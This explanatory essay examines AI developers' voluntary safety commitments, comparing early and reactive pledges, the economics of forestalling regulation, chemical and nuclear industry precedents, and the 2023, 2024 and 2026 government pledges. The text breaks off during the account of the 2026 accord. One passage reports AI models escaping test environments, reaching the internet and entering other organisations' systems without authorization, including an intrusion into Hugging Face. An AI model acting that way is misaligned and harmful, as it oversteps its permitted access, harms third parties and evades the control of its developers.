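# When AI companies commit to safety: acting before or after regulation, and the effects on control, liability and trust

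## What a corporate safety commitment is and what it means to keep control

A safety commitment is a company's public or contractual statement that it will or will not do something to limit harm from its artificial intelligence. Since 2023, the leading AI developers have made many. They have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, to publish the results, and to protect model weights, the files that hold what a model learned in training, from theft. Some have promised to stop training or releasing models if adequate safeguards are not ready. Most of these promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

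Legislatures mostly took up AI safety later, and many have not done so yet. Each developer could therefore set its own limits before anyone required it to, or wait for a lawmaker, a court or a large customer to set them. Does a company that goes first keep more control over its limits than one that waits?

Committing to safety before regulation could increase or reduce an AI company's control. A company that writes a rule early chooses the wording, and lawmakers may later copy it. But critics and plaintiffs can also hold the company to its published rule, while a rival that made no promises can't be accused of breaking one. Testing these possibilities requires defining both "commitment", which covers promises of very different legal force, and "control", which can mean at least four different things.

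### Five kinds of commitment

The most useful way to sort commitments is by who can enforce them.

A company that adopts a unilateral policy also enforces it. In September 2023, Anthropic issued such a policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities (Anthropic, 2023). Documents of this type are now generally called frontier safety frameworks.

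In a joint pledge, several companies make the same promises to a government, which can complain about a breach but cannot penalize it. The companies that signed one such pledge, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), intended their promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The parties to contracts and usage terms enforce them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI developers commonly publish acceptable use policies alongside new models. Developers also often disable the accounts of users who commit crimes. In these cases the company enforces rules on its customers, but a contract can also let a customer hold the company to a promise.

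A company can also negotiate a commitment with a public authority. The nearest AI example is modest. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes memoranda of understanding that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, examine models from OpenAI and Anthropic directly. Other industries have a stronger form, the consent order, which is a settlement that a regulator can enforce in court.

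The last category is statutory duties, which the state enforces. Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a large developer must publish a safety framework and publish a justification within thirty days of any material change to it (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*).

California's SB 53 fits awkwardly into the conventional view of regulation. In that view, as *Meta-Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Coglianese and Mendelson, 2010) describes it, the government either leaves a business to its own discretion or takes that discretion away by threatening sanctions. The paper sets out two alternatives, self-regulation and meta-regulation. Under meta-regulation, the state pushes companies to regulate themselves and supervises how they do it. SB 53 requires a developer to have a framework but lets the developer write most of it. Whether the developer has "lost control"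 therefore depends on which part of control is meant.

### The four powers that make up control

Control over a commitment is the power to write it, interpret it, revise it, and decide what happens after a breach. A company can lose any one of these powers and keep the rest.

An imaginary developer might publish this promise: "We will test every new frontier model for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. We will repeat the tests every three months. We will not release a model that gives meaningful help until safeguards are in place."

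Control starts with writing the commitment, and even a short text involves several choices. The developer chose to cover biological weapons but not cyberattacks. It focused on novices, though a model might help trained biologists far more, and it set the period at three months. When a company loses the power to write its commitment, legislators or a customer's lawyers make these choices instead.

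Applying a safety promise to a real model requires interpreting its terms. Suppose novices who use the model complete a laboratory protocol somewhat more often than novices with a search engine. Someone has to decide whether that is "meaningful help", just as someone has to decide whether a retrained version of last year's model is "new". At present, the developer usually decides. Bengio and colleagues found, as of February 2026, no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, and few outside assessments of whether developers comply with their own frameworks. A vague promise leaves more to interpret, so a company that answers to nobody for its interpretation gives up fairly little control by making one.

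Keeping control also means being able to revise the commitment. If the quarterly tests turn out to be rushed, the developer might change the interval from three months to six. The change may be sensible, but it weakens the promise, and under a unilateral policy no outsider has to agree to it.

When a developer misses a test date under a unilateral policy, it decides for itself how to respond. It might delay the next release, publish an apology, or conclude that the lapse did no harm and carry on. Even the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a pledge that companies made in front of governments, leaves much of this decision to the company, since the signers undertake to develop and review "internal accountability and governance frameworks."

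The example is partly real. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out. It called the definition of the interval ambiguous, lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, and judged that this and a few other shortfalls posed minimal risk. The delay was minor and the company disclosed it voluntarily, but Anthropic held all four powers itself.

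Now put the imaginary promise into each of the five legal forms. The powers move to different people.

| Form of the promise | Who writes it | Who interprets it | Who can revise it | Who decides what follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral policy | The company | The company | The company, at any time | The company, unless a court or regulator treats the policy as a promise to the public |
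| Joint pledge | The government and the signers together | In practice, each signer for itself | The signers and the government, though any signer can walk away | Nobody formally; critics and officials can complain |
| Contract with a customer | Both parties | Both parties, then a court | Both parties, unless the contract lets one side amend it | The customer, by leaving or suing |
| Negotiated undertaking | The company and the authority | The authority, and a court if the undertaking is binding | Both, by agreement | The authority, as far as the terms allow |
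| Statutory duty to have a framework | The legislature writes the duty, the company the framework | The company at first, then regulators and courts | The legislature for the duty, the company for the framework | Regulators and courts |

Real arrangements are messier than the table. The power in the last column is often the one outsiders miss most. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026, the French group CeSIA objected that it lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

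Of the four powers, revision has the best data. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions, and checked whether a reader could learn of each material change from the company's own account of the revision. On a strict reading, 64% of material changes went unidentified. The figure was 30% on a lenient reading, which gives credit if the account mentions the commitment but not how it changed. Three quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. Weakenings went unidentified more often (70%) than strengthenings (52%).

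An AI model did the first round of coding and Zhu was the only human to check it, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The gap between 64% and 30% also shows how much the result depends on the definition. The difference between weakenings and strengthenings is more reliable, since it appears in seven of the eight version pairs that allow the comparison. It suggests that companies use their power to revise mostly to weaken their promises, and that they publicize weakenings less than strengthenings.

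*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that a company may change a commitment because it has learned that the original was badly calibrated. Without a change log, however, outsiders cannot tell whether the company is applying what it learned or backsliding. Anthropic has recently helped with this by publishing redlines, marked-up copies that show every change to the text. It keeps the power to revise its commitments, but others can see what it revises.

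Control is not good in itself. A company may keep all four powers and use them well, but the people its models might harm have no say in how it uses them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticizes the voluntary commitments of frontier developers on this ground, because the companies revise them alone and affected parties have no way to contest what a company decides to release.

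### Early and reactive commitments

An early commitment is one a company makes before a law, lawsuit, incident or customer demand compels it. A reactive commitment comes after harm, or under a specific legal, political or commercial threat. A single promise can be both, because laws and incidents arrive at different times.

On 29 September 2026, for example, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House accord that calls for four layers of control over frontier models: internal monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the other three. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord created no new regulatory requirements.

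The accord came before federal legislation. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a stopgap for legislation that President Trump opposes and Congress remains stuck on.

The agreement came late and appears to have been a reaction to events. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. Duball traces the push for new safety measures to one of these incidents, an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The signers agreed that companies should ensure their models do not hack systems in unintended ways.

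It also came late relative to state law, as SB 53 had been in force for almost nine months. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws had called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot."

Calling a commitment early means very little without naming the event it preceded. The choice of event matters for control because a company that commits before a law but after an incident may still choose its own words, though the public is already watching for particular ones.

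### Why early and late companies are hard to compare

One way to test whether committing early makes a company behave better is to compare companies that committed early with those that committed late. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge on 30 yes-or-no indicators derived from the pledge, using only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

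That gap of 24.4 points is the sum of any effect that signing earlier had on the July companies and the difference that would have existed between the two groups anyway, had they all signed on the same day. The two can't be separated using the scores alone, so the gap shouldn't be read as the benefit of signing early. This is a selection problem, because companies or governments decide who signs early and who signs late for reasons that also affect how the companies behave afterwards.

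The second quantity is probably large. Both groups had more than fifteen months between signing and scoring, so two extra months of preparation cannot explain much of the difference in their scores. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the pledge better. The scores within the July group support this. By the end of 2024, six of its seven members belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, and those six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, level with the lowest scores in the September group. This is only one company, but signing early did not bring its score up to the others'.

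The scores also measure how much companies publish, so a company that protected its model weights very well but told nobody would get a zero for it. If companies that pledge early also tend to publish more, early signers will score higher than later ones even where their conduct is the same.

Selection can just as easily make companies that commit early look worse. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all signed the pledge in July 2023, and all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models got out of their test environments. This doesn't show that the pledge caused the incidents, because governments are likely to approach frontier companies first, and those companies also run the models most capable of breaking out of a test.

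Better evidence would come from cases where something other than the company's own choice determined when it committed, such as a legal threshold that applies to one developer and narrowly excludes another. The next best option is to compare a single company before and after it commits, though the technology and the politics will also have changed. Most of the record on AI companies allows neither comparison, and there is reason to doubt a simple comparison of companies that committed early with those that committed late, whichever group it favours.

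### Chronology, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies join in September.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit agree to publish frontier safety frameworks. Four more join later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.
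- January 2025: President Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which revokes federal AI safety requirements set under the previous administration.
- July 2025: The European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53, which takes effect on 1 January 2026.
- February 2026: Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, without the earlier unilateral pause commitments.
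- September 2026: Six companies sign the White House accord on frontier models.
- November 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and others sign the Paris Call for AI Safety.
- December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft are among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for AI development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, as reported by LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

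## Why a company might commit before it has to

A safety commitment costs money, and a company that makes one before the law requires it takes on an expense it could have put off. In the 1990s, when American manufacturers were cutting pollution that no law limited, economists studied why a company would do this. Their best-developed answer is forestalling, in which a company acts voluntarily to prevent, delay or weaken a law. The technical director of the US home appliance manufacturers' association once openly argued that an industry had to "move faster than the government" to avoid regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes him at the start, and it became one of the standard models of forestalling after a journal published it in 2000.

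### Two models of acting under a threat

In the simpler model, from Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a regulator and a polluting company negotiate over how much the company will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, a legislature imposes a cut with a known probability. With a single company, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, but the size of the agreed cut depends on how likely the legislature is to impose one.

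Suppose, for example, that a cut of *n* units costs the company *n*², so that each further unit costs more than the last, and that the law would require a cut of ten units, which would cost 100. If the law has a 50% chance of passing, the company expects to pay 50 and the regulator expects a cut of five units. A certain cut of seven units costs the company 49, so both sides prefer it to waiting to see whether the law passes. If the law has only a 10% chance, the regulator expects a cut of one unit and the company will refuse anything much above three. A deal is still possible, but the cut would be much smaller. Segerson and Miceli find that a strong enough threat can raise the agreed cut to the level that is best for society, though it may not.

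In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the companies face the public instead of a regulator. The companies are identical, and consumers buy their product but dislike its pollution. The companies move first and choose a voluntary cut in pollution, which may be zero. Consumers observe the cut and decide whether to organize, since organizing takes time and money. If they organize, both sides lobby, and the outcome is a mandatory cut on top of the voluntary one. Finally, the companies produce and sell.

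The result depends on how much it costs consumers to organize. They won't campaign if the voluntary cut is at least as good for them as what a campaign would win, minus its cost. The companies can therefore satisfy them with less than the law would have required. If organizing is very expensive, consumers won't campaign anyway, so the companies do nothing. As organizing gets cheaper, the companies have to offer more. If it gets cheap enough, preventing a campaign may cost the companies more than fighting one, and they may stop volunteering anything.

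Maxwell and colleagues argue that forestalling regulation can benefit consumers as well as companies. Companies do it only when it raises their profits. Consumers also gain, provided that lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is. A voluntary cut then improves what consumers would get from fighting for regulation, because they would end up with a larger total cut for less lobbying. If they still prefer not to fight, they must be better off than if they had fought companies that had done nothing.

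However, the comparison is with a political fight, which in the model produces too little pollution control because companies are fewer than consumers and find it easier to act together. A voluntary programme can be even further from the best policy. The model also leaves out people who are harmed by the pollution but neither buy the product nor lobby. Later models reach different overall conclusions. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, where green and industry lobbies compete to influence the legislature, an agreement that improves welfare always emerges. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

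Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary cut is binding, as when a company builds a cleaner process into its factory. This assumption matters a great deal for AI because a company can quickly rewrite a published safety policy, and most of the changes Zhu traced in AI developers' frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. If consumers knew that companies could undo the cut next year, they would have much less reason to refrain from lobbying for regulation.

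Maxwell and colleagues also looked for forestalling in data on seventeen toxic chemicals that US law did not restrict. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used conservation group membership per head to measure the threat of regulation, and found that states with higher membership had lower emissions per dollar of goods shipped. Emissions may also affect who joins such groups, so they first predicted membership from other facts about each state, including education and voting. This method works only if those facts are related to emissions solely through membership, which is doubtful. States with more graduates may also have newer factories, for example, so the results are consistent with forestalling but do not rule out other explanations.

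### A worked example

Simple arithmetic shows when forestalling a law saves a company money. Suppose the law would cost the company 100 and a voluntary programme would cost 20. The programme counts toward compliance, so if the law passes anyway, the company pays only another 80. Its expected cost is what it pays for certain, plus the chance of the law passing times what the law would add.

| Situation | Chance of a law without the programme | Chance with it | Expected cost without it | Expected cost with it |
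|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers undecided | 50% | 20% | 50 | 20 + 0.20 × 80 = 36 |
| Threat remote | 10% | 5% | 10 | 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24 |
| After a scandal | 90% | 80% | 90 | 20 + 0.80 × 80 = 84 |
| After a scandal, no credit toward compliance | 90% | 80% | 90 | 20 + 0.80 × 100 = 100 |

When the threat is remote, the programme loses money even if it removes the threat entirely, because it costs 20 and the expected loss is only 10. When lawmakers are undecided, it saves 14. After a scandal it saves only 6, and if the eventual law gives no credit for it, the company is 10 worse off than if it had waited.

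The best time to act is once lawmakers are interested but before they have made up their minds, provided a programme moves undecided lawmakers much further than determined ones, as the example assumes. If the programme instead cut the chance of a law by ten points in every case, acting at 50% would raise the expected cost from 50 to 52, while acting after the scandal, at 90%, would still save 6. This is because a company facing a near-certain law will have to spend most of the 20 anyway. To lower the expected cost, the programme has to cut the chance of a law by more than 2.5 points at 90%, compared with 12.5 at 50%. Without credit toward compliance, the cut has to be more than 20 points whatever the starting chance, so the case for acting late depends mainly on getting credit.

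The example treats the law's content as fixed, but the company may care about that as much as about whether the law passes. If lawmakers copy the programme and ask for nothing more, the company pays 20 in total instead of 100. Publishing a workable programme can also backfire by showing lawmakers that regulation is practical. If it raises the chance of the full law from 50% to 60%, the expected cost rises from 50 to 68. The example also leaves out the legal cost of breaking a promise and what other companies do.

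### Whether voluntary rules reduce support for laws

Voluntary action can forestall a law only if it makes people less eager for one. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tests this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials.

Some of the activists came from the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, which emailed a random sample of its members, donors and subscribers. Of these, 2,374 completed the survey in late 2013. The other activists had signed an online petition for action on climate change that Malhotra and colleagues co-sponsored. The researchers later emailed 10,710 of the signers, and 1,722 clicked through to the survey. They also surveyed a sample of the US public and two samples of officials.

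The questions covered six environmental issues. On plastic packaging, for example, respondents read a short case for and against a government ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drink, and said whether they supported a ban. They then answered again, supposing that all food and drink manufacturers had voluntarily raised the recycled content of their containers to at least 70% (30% in another version). In another scenario, only half of the manufacturers did so.

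Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

The survey is good evidence that voluntary action can reduce support for a law, since the effect appears among activists and officials as well as voters. But it may overstate how much an AI company could gain. Respondents had to take the voluntary action as given, whereas people who read an AI company's promise have to decide whether to believe it. The laws in the survey were also drastic, and five of the six issues involved a ban. Someone uneasy about banning plastic containers may welcome a milder alternative. A law like SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure, gives people less to be uneasy about, so a voluntary programme might reduce support for it less.

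### Free-riding

If the whole industry has to take part, each company has a reason to leave it to the others. Suppose five companies face the law in the worked example, which has a 50% chance of passing, and each company that adopts the programme lowers that chance by six points. If all five adopt it, the chance falls to 20% and each expects to pay 36. But if one company stays out while the other four adopt it, the chance is 26% and that company expects to pay only 26. Staying out is cheaper whatever the others do. If every company reasons this way, none adopts the programme and each expects to pay 50.

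The outcome changes if each company knows its own choice is decisive. Suppose lawmakers will hold off only if at least four of the five companies take part, and that holding off still leaves a 20% chance of a law. Once exactly four have joined, none of them wants to leave, because leaving would raise its expected cost from 36 to 50. The fifth company stays out and expects to pay 20. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) use a formal model in which the government threatens an emissions tax, and similarly find that a subgroup of companies still has reason to take part despite free-riding.

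Maxwell and colleagues find that companies can forestall a law under a wider range of conditions if they coordinate, and conclude that antitrust law should allow them to agree on voluntary pollution limits. They also cite a study by Arora and Cason that found voluntary cuts were more common in less concentrated industries, although one might expect free-riding to be worst where there are many companies. Maxwell and colleagues explain that the number of companies also affects how strict a law the public could win, and so how much there is to forestall.

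When AI companies make a joint safety pledge, it may matter which companies don't join. A company that stays out saves the cost of the programme and still gets most of the political benefit, unless its absence is enough to prompt legislation.

### When a company wants the law

A company may want a law, rather than try to avoid one, if the law would hurt its competitors more than itself. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this idea in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". Innes and Sam (2008) include it among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts.

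In the worked example, a company that has already spent 20 on the programme would pay another 80 if the law passed, while a competitor that waited would pay 100. If the law raised competitors' prices or drove some of them out, and the extra business was worth more than 80 to the early company, it would gain from the law and might lobby for it. An early commitment can therefore lead a company to support a law it would otherwise have opposed.

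A company that volunteers in order to forestall a law can be expected to oppose that law or try to weaken it, while one that hopes to raise its rivals' costs can be expected to ask lawmakers to make its own practices compulsory. A company that sincerely thinks everyone ought to follow those practices would ask for the same thing. When an AI developer asks for stricter law, as OpenAI has, the request alone therefore does not show whether the developer is sincere or wants to burden its rivals. Support for provisions that would burden it more than its competitors is stronger evidence of sincerity.

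### Motives outside the models

These models assume that a company cares only about profit, but the people who run an AI company may limit their product because they believe it could do enormous harm. In the worked example, the programme leaves the company 14 worse off when the threat of a law is remote, so a company that adopts it anyway must have some other reason that it values at 14 or more. Commitments made when no law is in sight are therefore better evidence of such a belief than commitments made during a legislative fight, though the company could have other reasons for making them.

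Committing early may help a company recruit and keep researchers. Few people can build frontier models, and some of them care how their employer handles the risks. If a safety policy persuades a handful of them to join, or stops them leaving for a competitor, it might pay for itself. I expect this motive to matter more in AI than in chemicals, where a company depends less on a small group of people who can easily find work elsewhere.

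Customers may also reward a safer company. *The Design of Voluntary Agreements in Oligopolistic Markets* (Brau and Carraro, 2011) lists demand from customers who value a green reputation among the reasons for voluntary agreements. But in a summary of the experiments for Stanford GSB (2019), Malhotra notes that some studies find ordinary consumers sensitive to price and not much interested in corporate responsibility. This is part of why he and his co-authors looked for a political motive. Businesses that buy AI may care more about safety, because a failure in the model can make their own product fail.

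Governments can reward early action too. Innes and Sam describe a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits.

A company's motive affects how long its promise is likely to last. Unlike a company that acts from conviction, one that only wanted to forestall a law has good reason to weaken its programme once the threat of that law has passed.

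### Responsible Care after Bhopal

The chemical industry is the best-studied case. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and industry polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

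Responsible Care was a response to Bhopal, but it came before any further regulation. Basta, writing in the trade press, reports the view that it began as a defensive move to prevent "an avalanche of regulation". However, a 1986 law already required companies to report their toxic emissions.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme that had ten principles, six codes and more than 100 management practices but didn't require any particular level of emissions. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results. A board member of the association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements.

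King and Lenox used the reports required by the 1986 law to measure what companies did. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

The companies that joined were mostly the ones that theory would predict. They were larger and better known and did more of their business in chemicals, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. They were also dirtier than other companies in the same lines of business.

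Joining does not seem to have made members cleaner. They improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of annual changes, about 0.4. The difference is not statistically significant when each company is compared only with itself over time. The result is clearer in a separate analysis of total emissions, where non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990 and members' rose by about 2.

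Members may have reported emissions more carefully or already made the easy cuts. King and Lenox also suggest that Responsible Care may have directed public attention toward companies outside it, in which case some of its benefit would show up among non-members. The codes also covered more than emissions. Still, the study provides no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that it slowed it.

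The worked example shows why sanctions matter. A company that adopts the programme fully expects to pay 36. Suppose it joins but spends only 2 of the promised 20, and nobody can tell. It gets the same reduction in the chance of a law and expects to pay 2 + 0.20 × 98, or 21.6. Cheating saves 14.4, so a penalty deters it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds 14.4. In Responsible Care, both the penalty and the chance of getting caught were close to zero. Dirty companies could also use membership as cover. According to Maxwell and colleagues, at least one member, Union Carbide, had already used the programme as a reason to refuse stricter environmental practices.

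King and Lenox add that the industry was protecting its reputation more than the air or water. Fishermen who overfish lose their own catch, so they benefit directly from keeping to a shared limit. A chemical company benefits from cutting emissions only as far as people notice, and a trade association can influence what people notice without changing what its members emit.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

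American nuclear operators responded to a disaster in a similar way, but with a different result. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

If an operator ignored INPO, INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had the power to close a plant. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. Operators therefore knew that a bad evaluation could lead to a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

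Besides sanctions, the nuclear industry differed from the chemical industry in having fewer companies and regulation that limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival. It is impossible to tell from two industries alone how much each difference mattered. Frontier AI has few companies, like nuclear power, but they compete hard, like chemical companies, so it is risky to assume that a body like INPO would work as well without a regulator behind it.

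King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company's conduct and have no stake in excusing it. These could be regulators, independent certifiers, or journalists and campaign groups with good data. The chemical industry moved some way in this direction. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that industry representatives responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

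## Pledges made to governments while laws were pending

AI companies have made three prominent pledges to governments while laws were under discussion: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026. None carried a penalty for breaking it, and Congress has still not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. That could be because the pledges forestalled one, or because Congress was never going to pass one.

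### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies signed the first pledge, a three-page document in which the Biden administration set out eight commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. When the first companies signed, the administration was preparing an executive order on AI, members of Congress were discussing legislation, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The White House presented the pledge as a step toward law, "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime."

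The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests would check whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or copy itself. The companies would also protect model weights, pay outsiders who reported flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to share information about risks, research harms to society, and build AI for problems such as climate change.

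Some of these promises are easy to check, such as publishing a safety report with major new models. Others are so loose that a company could hardly break them. For example, the signers agreed to "work toward" sharing information and to "commit generally" to protecting children and advancing privacy.

The scope also changed between the two rounds. In July, promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind its competitors could therefore release its best model yet without having promised to test it. The September version closed that gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's existing best. It still excluded cheaper or smaller models less powerful than the company's best, even if many more people would use them.

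The commitments were to last only until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", so a company that signed the pledge could not easily argue that regulation was unnecessary. But the drafters did not specify whose regulations would count or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same. California's SB 53, for example, covers safety frameworks but not watermarks, so signers could disagree about whether it had ended their promise on safety testing or left the whole pledge in force.

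A form of regulation followed in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but as Wang and colleagues point out, this did not undo the companies' own commitments.

### How far companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check on the 2023 pledge, scoring the signers on 30 indicators taken word for word from its text. Each of the eight commitments had between two and seven indicators. For the commitment on model weights, for example, they looked for evidence of cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights.

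Wang and colleagues searched each company's publications by hand and with an AI search tool, and judged each company by its flagship model at the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is weaker agreement than it sounds. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the pledge's vague wording.

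| Signed | Score of each company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Adobe 50.0%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Cohere 43.3%, Palantir 36.7%, Scale AI 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

The paper's text gives Adobe's score as 36.7%, but the averages it reports are correct only if Adobe scored 50.0%, so the table uses 50.0%. The average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. Apple's score is hard to compare with the others because Apple was scored five months after signing, while the other companies were scored at least fifteen months after.

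The scores varied even more by type of promise. Marking AI-generated content scored highest, at 92.2%, but half the companies made no models that produce images or audio and so passed automatically. The other eight averaged about 84%. Without this commitment, the overall average falls from 53% to about 47%.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 published nothing that met any of the three indicators, and the highest scorers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, met two each. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its other results, because the remaining two companies, Google and Amazon, must have met one indicator each, making the total eight out of 48.

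Companies scored an average of 34.4% on paying outsiders to report flaws. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Customers want to know what a product can do, so companies would have published this anyway.

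These scores may be too low because companies got no credit for what they kept private, and most of the eight commitments did not require them to publish anything. The scores may also be too high because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

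The study also has no baseline, so it shows which practices companies had disclosed by the end of 2024 but not which ones the pledge caused. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report after six months on what they changed. Without such reports, a government that accepts a pledge in place of a law cannot tell whether the pledge changed what companies do.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

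The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the AI summit in Seoul, announced the second pledge in May 2024. The signers promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to state the level of risk the company considered intolerable. The companies promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they could not keep below that level.

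This promise was much stronger than any in the 2023 pledge, and it had a deadline that outsiders could check. But it let each company make the most important decision, which was where to set the threshold. A company could comply fully by choosing one it did not expect to reach. Companies also had to explain how outsiders took part in assessing the risks, but they could answer that none did.

Again, there was no penalty, and one would have been hard to create because the signers included companies from China, South Korea, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and no single legislature had power over all of them. Voluntary pledges have an advantage over national laws here, because they can include companies from all these countries.

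The pledge led to documents that outsiders could examine, including many of the frameworks whose revisions Zhu later traced. But Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the summit, so for some companies the pledge mostly confirmed what they were already doing.

The most important pending law was the EU's AI Act, which EU governments gave final approval that same month. California's senate passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

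### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

Meta wrote the first draft of the third pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had at a state dinner the week before the signing. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, adds that Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before their lunch with President Trump on 29 September. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gathered support, and he and administration officials helped shape the text.

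Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos were at the lunch. Neither company was among the six signers, although both had signed the 2023 pledge.

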